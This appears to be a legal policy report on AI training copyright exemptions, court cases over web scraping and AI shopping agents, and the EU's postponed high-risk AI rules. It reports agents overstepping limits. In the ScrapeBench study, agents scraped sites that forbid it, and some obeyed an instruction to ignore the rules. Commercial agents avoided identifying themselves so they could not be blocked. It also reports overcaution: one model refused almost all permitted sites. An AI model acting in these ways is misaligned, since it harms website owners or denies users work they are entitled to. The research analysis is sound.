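Legislators made a stronger competitive argument for the research exemption than for Article 4, though the research exemption benefits companies less. They warned that without legal certainty for research, "the Union's competitive position as a research area will suffer". For Article 4, they cited the need to "encourage innovation also in the private sector".

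| Rule | Who may copy | Can owners opt out? | Is lawful access required? | Can a contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | No | No | The article has no rule on this |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | No | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 3 | Research and heritage bodies | No | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ignoring a machine-readable refusal can be more serious misconduct in the EU than in Japan or Singapore. Under the EU opt-out, a crawler that ignores a valid refusal loses the exemption, and its copying may then infringe copyright. In Japan and Singapore, the same refusal does not remove the exemption.

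It is less clear what counts as a valid opt-out. The preamble to the EU copyright directive accepts one in a website's terms and conditions. But in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer whose picture agency had banned automated copying in ordinary prose, partly because software in 2021 could not reliably have read the ban. The defendant, the nonprofit LAION, had compiled a large index of online images that companies used to train commercial image generators. The lower court had accepted that LAION still qualified for the research exemption, so a distinction between research and commerce may be easy to get around.

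Opt-outs also make copyright owners responsible for refusing AI training. The Singapore Academy notes that a traditional robots.txt file can refuse only a crawler whose name the website owner knows. This is a particular problem with agents that do not identify themselves. Bersh, in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that the opt-out conflicts with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, under which protection is automatic and requires no formality.

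### Governments that held back

Britain has allowed text and data mining for non-commercial research since 2014. In June 2022 the government proposed to extend this to any purpose, including commercial AI, with no opt-out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and a minister told Parliament in February 2023 that the plan would not go ahead. In December 2024 a new government proposed a European-style exemption that rights holders could opt out of. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 3% supported that option and 88% wanted developers to obtain a licence in every case.

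The opposition moved to Parliament, where the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to try to protect creators. The resulting act required ministers to publish an economic assessment, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released its *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* (2026) in March 2026. In the accompanying report, the government dropped its preference for an exemption with an opt-out but had no replacement ready.

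Australia rejected an exemption more quickly. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea of an exemption for text and data mining. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out in October and asked an expert group to consider licensing instead. In India, a government committee proposed in December 2025 that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed if they paid royalties to a central body. Owners would not be able to refuse. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exemption with an opt-out.

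India's proposal would give developers access to copyrighted work without making creators bear the whole cost. It would still favour domestic industry over creators unwilling to sell at any price.

Japan has kept its exemption but made it less comfortable to rely on. *Japan's AI copyright bargain* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that the country's 2026 intellectual property strategy leaves AI training largely protected but adds transparency rules, talks on paying creators, controls on web crawling and possible protection for voices. Seth Hays, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, had already described pressure from Japanese publishers, who complained that AI search products compete with news sites without sending them readers.

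### What courts decided

Judges have faced similar questions under statutes that predate generative AI and were not written for AI training. Their rulings conflict, but several depend on how the developer obtained the works or on what the model produces.

#### United States

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books the company had used to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, because using books to train a model to produce new text serves a very different purpose from that of the books. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but that fair use did not excuse downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library.

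The second half of the ruling exposed Anthropic to large damages, which under American law are at least $750 per infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The sum was a record for an American copyright case, but less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had valued the company that month.

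Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta won against 13 authors, but Chhabria attributed the result to their weak evidence and thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He worried mainly that a model could dilute the market with competing books even if it never copied a sentence. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write.

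Meta had argued that the public would suffer if developers could not train on protected works without paying. Chhabria called the idea that adverse copyright rulings would halt the technology "ridiculous". He reasoned that companies expecting billions or even trillions of dollars from these products would find a way to pay for the works if they needed them. In the terms of the earlier model, he thought the competitive loss from enforcement, L, was much smaller than Meta implied. He did not need to estimate L, and his argument has little bearing on start-ups that cannot afford licences.

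A third judge had rejected fair use in February 2025, in a case against Ross Intelligence, which copied a rival's legal summaries to train its own research tool. The tool was not generative, so the ruling is an imperfect guide to cases about chatbots.

#### Europe

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that memorisation is a form of copying, and that Germany's version of Article 4, which exempts copying for analysis, does not cover such copying. The judgment was open to appeal.

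A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because, as the Singapore Academy notes, it struggled to prove that the copying had taken place in Britain. It then argued that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store the pictures, but later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

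The Getty case suggests that developers can evade Britain's strict law the way Google kept its book scanning beyond the reach of European copyright.

In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot counts as copying, whether Article 4 covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when the chatbot's answers resemble a publisher's text. The Court of Justice's interpretation binds national courts throughout the EU, so this case can settle disagreements that the Munich court could not.

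### Do exemptions attract AI development?

*Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Christian Peukert, provides the most useful independent evidence. It sorts countries into three groups by the breadth of their copyright exceptions and compares their AI research papers, open-source projects, patents and new ventures. Peukert reports in an article for CEPA that, after allowing for income, population and research spending, the permissive countries produce 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than the restrictive ones.

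These differences are large, but copyright law may not have caused them. Countries with strong technology industries may adopt permissive rules because those industries ask for them. The permissive group also includes the United States, which has many other advantages, and Britain, which exempts only non-commercial research. Moving Britain to a stricter group would probably narrow the gap, since its AI sector is relatively strong. A more convincing study would compare Japan and Singapore, before and after they changed their laws, with similar countries.

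Peukert also warns that generous exceptions may be self-defeating, because creators who earn nothing from AI may publish less or hide their work. He prefers a mandatory licence with guaranteed payment. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) examines the same trade-off using a formal model and the history of digital markets.

Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (August 2026) compared seven Asia-Pacific countries and found that those with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better, particularly in AI research. Its public summary calls it a consulting report and names no client. Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of copyright from the effects of wealth, talent or computing power. Douzenis's *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* summarises the research and cites Peukert's figures of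 38% and 32% as supporting evidence, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Douzenis acknowledges exceptions to the pattern. Singapore ranks first for both copyright flexibility and clarity, and performs well throughout. Australia has the least flexible rules of the seven and performs modestly in advanced AI research, but it has substantial investment in digital infrastructure. Japan's permissive law has not made up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

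Technology companies have paid for more dramatic estimates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, commissioned a study of Britain from the consultancy Europe Economics. In its survey, 66% of respondents said that some projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected TDM and Britain did not. The study estimated that investment in AI that relies on TDM would be 17–38% lower. Respondents knew what was at stake and did not have to act on their answers. CCIA's European arm and Google also commissioned Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, which estimates the value of the EU's commercial exemption.

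The News Media Association and two other publishing bodies commissioned a critique of three industry studies, presented in the association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026). According to the critique, the studies ignore larger obstacles such as energy, skills and computing power, and none counts the cost to creative industries, which contribute about £146 billion a year to the British economy. The second point is especially damaging because a government cannot tell whether an exemption makes the country richer by looking only at the industry that benefits.

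The evidence suggests that clear permission helps AI developers somewhat, but that other conditions matter more. It gives no reliable estimate of how much AI activity any country gained by passing an exemption.

### The exemptions against the five tests

The evidence here supports the first prediction, that officials cite competitiveness. Japan, Singapore and the EU each gave economic reasons when officially explaining a specific law. But Japanese and Singaporean officials also said that copyright owners would lose little or nothing. If they believed that, they would have had reason to pass the exemptions even without a foreign rival. Hays adds another motive, the hope that AI would raise productivity as the population ages.

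The second prediction largely fails, because none of these exemptions depends on a developer's nationality. They depend on where the copying takes place, so an American company can train in Tokyo on the same terms as a Japanese one. That fits a government that wants to attract investment, but it is a weaker form of industrial policy than shielding domestic firms. It also gives critics an argument. The News Media Association says a British exemption might simply move money from British creators to American technology companies.

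Where the victims are seems to matter, consistent with the third prediction. Most works in a global training set come from outside Singapore, and the Academy thinks Singapore's exemption can cover works from countries with reciprocal copyright protection. The domestic share of the harm, d in the earlier formula, is therefore small. Britain and Australia, where domestic creators had more to lose, held back. Japan fits this pattern less well because it has a huge creative industry and the most permissive law. Its legislators probably expected almost no harm when they acted in 2018, since machine learning was then mostly used for classification.

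The fourth prediction has less support. Ueno lists TDM exemptions in Britain, Germany, France, the EU, Switzerland and Singapore between 2014 and 2021, all after Japan's. Countries may have been copying rivals, but they were also responding to the same technology. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, competition intensified and some governments grew more cautious. In the United States, President Trump argued in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book, and that China was not doing so. Congress passed no exemption, and Ritti (2026), in *AI to stay top of mind for copyright holders, practitioners worldwide*, expected the country to let its courts set the boundaries.

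The fifth prediction has the best support. Britain twice retreated from a proposed exemption after creators organised, Australia ruled one out amid similar opposition, and Japan added conditions around its exemption as publishers' complaints grew. Publishers are also effective lobbyists, so these decisions may reflect capture by publishers instead of by AI companies. The harm had also become more concrete, because AI systems could by then produce songs, pictures and articles that competed with the originals. Under either explanation, concern for competitiveness did not outweigh opposition from well-organised victims at home.

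### Tolerance or an ordinary legislative choice?

There is a good case that an exemption does not amount to tolerating misconduct. Copyright has long had exceptions, such as those for quotation, teaching and private study, and legislators regularly redraw them as technology changes. They vote in public, can hear from those who stand to lose, and can reverse the decision. On this view, a text and data mining exemption is no more suspicious than a planning law that lets people build where they previously could not.

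However, an exemption can harm authors as much as quiet non-enforcement would. If anything, it can harm them more, because it also removes their right to sue. Anthropic's settlement showed that private enforcement is powerful in this field, and prosecutors could not have prevented that payment by declining to act.

Knowing what legislators believed about the harm helps to decide between these views. Japan's 2018 exemption was an ordinary legislative choice, based on a plausible claim that data analysis would not reduce authors' sales, with a proviso in case the claim proved wrong. If a government learns that the exempted copying does substantial damage and keeps the exemption because it fears losing AI investment, its choice is much closer to tolerance. Japan's current position lies between the two, since the government still protects training but has begun to address creators' losses. How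 close it is to tolerance depends largely on whether the courts enforce the proviso. Hays found that no litigation had tested it, though Douzenis reports that recent lawsuits are adding uncertainty.

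## Scraping case law and agents that enter websites

A copyright exemption can let a developer copy a web page, but it does not give the developer's software permission to visit the site. Website owners have fought unwanted automated visitors in court since about 2000, using laws on trespass, hacking and contracts. AI agents have revived the dispute because they routinely visit sites that forbid scraping, often for a customer with an account there.

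### How agents treat websites' rules

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested six AI models on 1,895 of the world's most visited websites. From the sites' terms of service and robots.txt files, they found that 1,626 explicitly prohibited scraping and 269 did not. They then told each agent to scrape a site's landing page and gave it a tool for fetching pages. They counted a violation if an agent fetched anything other than the legal terms or robots.txt from a site that prohibited scraping.

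Given only this instruction, five of the six agents almost never left prohibited sites alone. The researchers also tried prompts that drew attention to the rules, and one that told the agent to ignore them. They gave 180 people a similar choice. The table shows the percentage of prohibited sites that each left alone.

| | Plain instruction | Links to the rules | Full rules and a strong legal warning | Instruction to ignore the rules |
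|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5 | 85.9 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6 | 85.7 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 11.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7 | 62.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.2 | 11 | 7.9 | 59.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| People | 48.9 | 57.3 | 65.1 | Not tested |

Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the prohibited sites, but under the same prompt it also refused 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the words "ignore the terms" rather than to the terms themselves. It was much better at telling the two groups apart when the researchers pasted the rules into the prompt without a warning, leaving 83.6% of the prohibited sites alone and wrongly refusing 8.2% of the others.

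Agents given links to the rules usually opened them and scraped anyway. The agent gave a reason in 535 of the 1,260 violations the researchers sampled. In about 70% of those 535, it had found nothing against scraping in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. This mistake is easy to make because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms, and in fewer than 1% it dismissed them as not binding. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, but these answers suggest poor legal reading more than defiance.

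The human participants saw 15 sites each and decided whether to press a "scrape" button. Under the plain instruction, they refused to scrape 48.9% of the prohibited sites but also 38.9% of the permitted ones, so they were cautious but didn't distinguish well between the two. The paper's summary calls people's compliance comparable to that of agents, but this fits only the results under the strong warning.

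The benchmark counts a single fetch of a landing page as a violation, though this is much like opening a home page in a browser and does the owner almost no harm. Imperial and colleagues do not claim that any particular fetch was illegal. They also tested only short tasks on popular English-language sites, using models that companies have since largely replaced. The results show whether agents respect stated rules by default, but they are little evidence of how much damage agents do.

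The paper also suggests that better compliance is technically easy. Few users will paste a website's terms into a prompt, but a developer could make its agent load them automatically, and the paper proposes that governments might require something similar. The larger drawback would be that agents then had to decline tasks, since about 86% of the sites in the sample prohibit scraping.

### The American law of access

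The early cases relied on trespass to chattels, an old claim against interfering with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California stopped an auction aggregator from crawling eBay. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) reports that the crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The judge worried that other aggregators would follow and together overwhelm the site. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over mass emails to Intel's employees because the emails had not damaged or impaired the company's computers. A site owner would find it hard to sue on this basis over an agent that loads a few pages for one shopper, unless the owner could show that many such agents together did harm.

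#### Hacking law

Website owners then turned to the CFAA, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the user is allowed to access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of the police officer and the licence plate, the Supreme Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. A person who is allowed to access part of a computer does not violate the CFAA by accessing it for an improper reason. The Court did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

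The following year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this reasoning to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, a small analytics company, had kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn demanded that it stop. The court concluded that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view without logging in, because they have no gate. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the parties settled with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

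The rule is different for pages behind a password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their login details. Continuing after a formal demand to stop then counts as unauthorised access, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That precedent was an obvious threat to agents that log in for their users.

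#### Contracts and robots.txt

Contract claims depend on what the visitor agreed to. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli data-collection company, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both services, but in January 2024 a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit it from collecting public pages while logged out. A few months later another judge dismissed a similar suit by X, partly because federal copyright law pre-empted X's attempt to control the copying of public posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

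Contract law is more effective against an agent that uses a customer's account than against an anonymous crawler. But it tends to hold the wrong party liable, because the customer accepted the terms and the company that built the agent may not have.

The robots.txt file has little legal force of its own in the United States. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed the publisher's robots.txt instructions. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A website owner could still use the file as evidence that a visitor knew the owner's wishes. In Europe the file can also serve as a copyright opt-out, though that governs copying more than entry to a site.

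### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The March 2026 order that barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days (Bloomberg Law: *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out in August. The appeal produced the first federal appellate ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant. If the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

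Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that let Amazon block it, as described in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and formally demanded that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart.

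#### Whose permission counts?

The district court held that the customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's authorisation, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, argued that the judge should have followed *hiQ* instead of *Power Ventures*. But the judge's choice was understandable, because *hiQ* concerned public pages and a customer's Amazon account is behind a password.

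At the hearing in June, the appeals judges kept returning to the question of who was entering Amazon's computers. Circuit Judge Eric Tung suggested one possibility was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then goes in, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Another possibility was that the user went in and brought a tool.

On August 4 the court chose the second picture. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The judges found that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, since only the user's browser does. They also decided that Perplexity does not use the assistant to gain entry, because the user gains entry with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the intruder either, since the statute applies to persons and the assistant is a tool,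 "however advanced" it may be.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case like this one. If Perplexity's access counted as breaking in, its users might have been helping it commit a crime.

Under this reasoning, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so the judges did not have to say whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects. That question had decided the case in the lower court. *Power Ventures* remains good law for a company that enters a platform's computers itself.

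#### What the ruling leaves open

The decision depends heavily on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that contacts websites from its maker's servers, even if it did the same shopping. It is odd for liability to depend on this, since neither the customer nor Amazon would notice much difference.

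The ruling is also of little help to a company whose agents break into systems during its own tests. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked its agent to visit the site, but no outside customer had sent OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity still faces other legal issues. The court expressly left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks where that leaves users. If they are the ones entering the site, Amazon could in theory sue its own customers. That would be bad for business, so the terms may be more useful for justifying blocks on agents than for bringing lawsuits.

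On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

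Amazon took the same approach to Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which it began blocking on September 20. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the shoppers had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that robots.txt was no help because Muse had no declared name for Amazon to list in the file. Amazon has the engineers to detect and block agents, but a small retailer with the same objection would depend much more on the law.

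### Reddit's suits over AI data

Reddit has used a different legal approach, partly because its users own the copyright in their posts. It sued Anthropic in a California court in June 2025 for breach of contract, trespass to chattels and unfair competition, among other claims. It alleged that Anthropic's software had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the allegations.

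In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies in New York. It accused the three of collecting its users' posts from Google's search results and Perplexity of buying such data. Its main claim was that the defendants had bypassed technical measures protecting copyrighted works, which is a separate violation from copying under federal law. Such a claim could help a platform that does not own the content, though a court must first accept that the measures control access.

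Reddit was willing to let AI developers use its posts, and had already sold access to Google and OpenAI. Its lawsuits against companies that allegedly took the posts without paying are partly an attempt to defend the price of that access. If courts enforce Reddit's rules, AI developers would probably license more data and the industry would lose less than it would under an outright ban.

### Europe and China

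A 1996 directive gives European website owners a right that has no close American equivalent. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can for 15 years stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Repeated extraction of small parts can also infringe the right. A service that systematically collects a whole catalogue therefore risks infringing, while an agent that reads a few listings for one user is probably safe.

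The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the database right in 2021, in a dispute between a Latvian job site and a search engine that indexed its advertisements. It held that extraction infringes the right only if it threatens the owner's chance to recover its investment. National courts must also consider the interest of users and competitors in accessing the information and using it to build innovative products. In 2015 the Court held that Ryanair could use its contract terms to restrict scraping of flight data if neither copyright nor the database right protected that data.

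Only database makers based in the EU qualify for the right. This is open favouritism by nationality, but it favours data owners over scrapers, and a government eager to help its AI agents would want the opposite.

Data protection law also restricts scraping. The GDPR covers personal data even when it is public, so a scraper needs a lawful reason to collect it. France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022. Two years later it fined KASPR, a French company that had collected contact details from LinkedIn, €240,000. Clearview had gathered billions of facial images and ignored an order to stop, and KASPR was a much smaller business, so the gap between the fines is not enough to show that the regulator favoured a French company.

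Chinese courts have mostly treated scraping as unfair competition. In *Dianping v. Baidu*, a Shanghai court ordered Baidu to pay about 3 million yuan for filling its map service with Dianping's restaurant reviews. Baidu had obeyed Dianping's robots.txt file, but the court held that permission to crawl did not include permission to build a substitute. In a 2016 case between Weibo and the networking app Maimai, a Beijing court required three consents before an outside company could take user data through the platform. The user must agree to the platform's collection, the platform must agree to share the data, and the user must agree to the outside company's use. Perplexity would have struggled to meet that rule because it lacked the platform's consent.

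China made its rules on taking competitors' data more explicit in a revision of its Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025. The law forbids businesses to use fraud, coercion, bypassing of technical controls or other improper means to obtain or use data that a competitor lawfully holds, if this harms the competitor and disrupts the market. Courts had previously relied mostly on general duties of good faith and business ethics. The law also covers conduct abroad that disrupts the Chinese market. China tightened this rule while trying to catch up in AI, which is some evidence against the idea that competition always pushes governments towards leniency. But the rule protects large Chinese platforms, several of which also build AI.

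### Are these rulings a form of state favour?

Judges do mention innovation. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an injunction against Perplexity would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that one judge had already worried at the June hearing about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban. In *hiQ*, the same court feared that platforms could become information monopolies.

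In these remarks, the judges had in mind rivalry between established platforms and newcomers, not between countries. Perplexity encouraged that view by arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Comments on new technology are routine because American judges have to consider the public interest before granting a preliminary injunction.

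Another reason for doubt is that both parties are American. The caption of the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) lists Amazon's retail subsidiary and Perplexity as Delaware companies, so a court that wanted to help the American AI industry would have had no obvious side to take.

| Case | Website owner | Automated visitor | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
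| *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* | American | American | Website owner |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* | American | American | Visitor on hacking law, owner on contract |
| *Meta v. Bright Data* | American | Israeli | Visitor |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | American | American | Visitor on hacking law so far |
| *Dianping v. Baidu* | Chinese | Chinese | Website owner |
| *Weibo v. Maimai* | Chinese | Chinese | Website owner |

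The few cross-border disputes do not show a consistent preference for domestic companies either. Bright Data, a foreign company, beat Meta in an American court. In another American case, a jury found in 2024 that Booking.com, part of an American group, had violated the CFAA in obtaining fares from Ryanair, an Irish airline. The judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved the minimum $5,000 in losses. That requirement is in the statute and applies to American plaintiffs too, so the decision is weak evidence of favouritism.

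These rulings are therefore weak evidence for the competitiveness explanation. Most are decisions on the merits, which fall outside the earlier definition of tolerance. No prosecutor or regulator brought any of the cases in the table, so they show more about private enforcement than about officials' choices. If American leniency towards agents on websites is deliberate, Congress is a better place to look for it, since it has left judges to apply a 1986 hacking law to software that the law's drafters could not have foreseen.

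### The case for wider agent access

Leniency may also be right because some of the rules that agents break are bad. Pattison and colleagues argue that a person who is entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. They see the agent as a way to exercise a right the user already has, much like a choice of browser. Kolt, one of the paper's authors, also helped create ScrapeBench. The two projects are compatible because an agent can break a website's rules even if those rules ought to change.

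The argument has three parts. The first is delegation, the presumption that users may act through agents. The second is transparency, meaning that websites should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them. The third is proportionality, under which a website may restrict agents only to deal with concrete risks, and only by the least restrictive means available. A website could legitimately block an agent because of fraud, server costs, other people's privacy or unlawful conduct, but not to lock in customers or protect its own AI assistant.

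A website can usually stop a customer from lending an account to a friend, but Pattison and colleagues argue that lending it to an AI agent is different because the friend gets something they might otherwise have paid for, whereas the agent gains nothing for itself. That is true of the software, but the company behind it may earn subscription fees and learn from what the agent sees. Their argument is stronger for an agent that only passes information to its user.

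Platforms also warn about costs, and some told the researchers that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. People who use agents may also not see the advertisements that pay for much of the free web. Pattison and colleagues point out that users may already block advertisements, and suggest that agents could make small payments for content. These payments might work well for publishers, but few websites could give up advertising until the payments were widespread.

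Even on this generous view, Perplexity's and Meta's agents would fall short of the transparency that Pattison and colleagues ask for in return for access. Comet's assistant did not identify itself to Amazon, and Amazon says the same of Muse. Amazon, which has its own AI shopping tools, would have to show that it imposed its ban for security and not to keep rivals out. The delegation principle would excuse many of the fetches that ScrapeBench counted as violations, since a user may normally open a landing page, but it would not cover an agent that collected training data for its developer along the way.

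Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could already act against websites that secretly block agents while advertising open access. A broader right of access for agents would probably need legislation, and Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026. The wording of such laws would be better evidence of national favouritism than the court cases are. A law that reserved access for agents from approved countries would look much more like industrial policy than one that covered every properly identified agent, which would help foreign developers as much as domestic ones.

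## AI laws with delayed duties or no penalties

A government can pass an AI law and still withhold much of its force. The European Union postponed duties, South Korea suspended fines, and Japan left out penalties. India published guidance instead of legislating, and British ministers promised a bill and then put it off. Governments and legislatures made these choices, unlike the rulings on scraping, which came from courts.

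### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as education, hiring and the administration of justice. The companies that supply these systems must manage risks, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible.

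The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first high-risk duties. Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun.

| Duty | Original start | New start |
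|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

For some systems the delay amounts to an exemption. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and once a company has sold one unit, it may keep selling the same model. The original Act had a similar rule, but the later dates give companies at least another year to use it. The exemption may not last long for agents, since their makers tend to update them often. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

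The delay did not affect the Act's bans on the most harmful practices, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly, which have applied since February 2025. The omnibus also banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

#### Unfinished standards or competitiveness?

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, so companies would have had no standard to follow at the original deadline.

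Still, the EU did not have to wait for the standards to be finished. Companies can comply without them, and the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" when the standards process fails. The EU also began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on schedule in August 2026. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards for those models by October and instead pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice.

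In the Commission's proposal, the final dates were the latest on which the duties could start, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, so an earlier start was possible. The adopted law makes those dates fixed. Companies gain certainty, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

Competitiveness was a stated aim of the wider package. The European Commission introduced its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. The Council, which represents national governments, called the law "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". But the part of the regulation that justifies the new dates mentions only the missing standards and authorities, and the cost of applying the duties without them.

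Unfinished standards cannot explain some of the omnibus's other changes, which look more like an attempt to reduce costs. The omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk category, softens a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and lowers the maximum fines for companies that have just outgrown the legal definition of a small business. The delay was probably meant both to allow time for the standards and to reduce costs.

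#### The case for waiting

Defenders of the delay argue that enforcing rules before they are ready hurts small firms most. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means and can absorb the cost of guessing wrong, while a start-up may have to abandon its product. Even deciding whether the duties apply is difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that in a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40% to one of the Act's risk categories.

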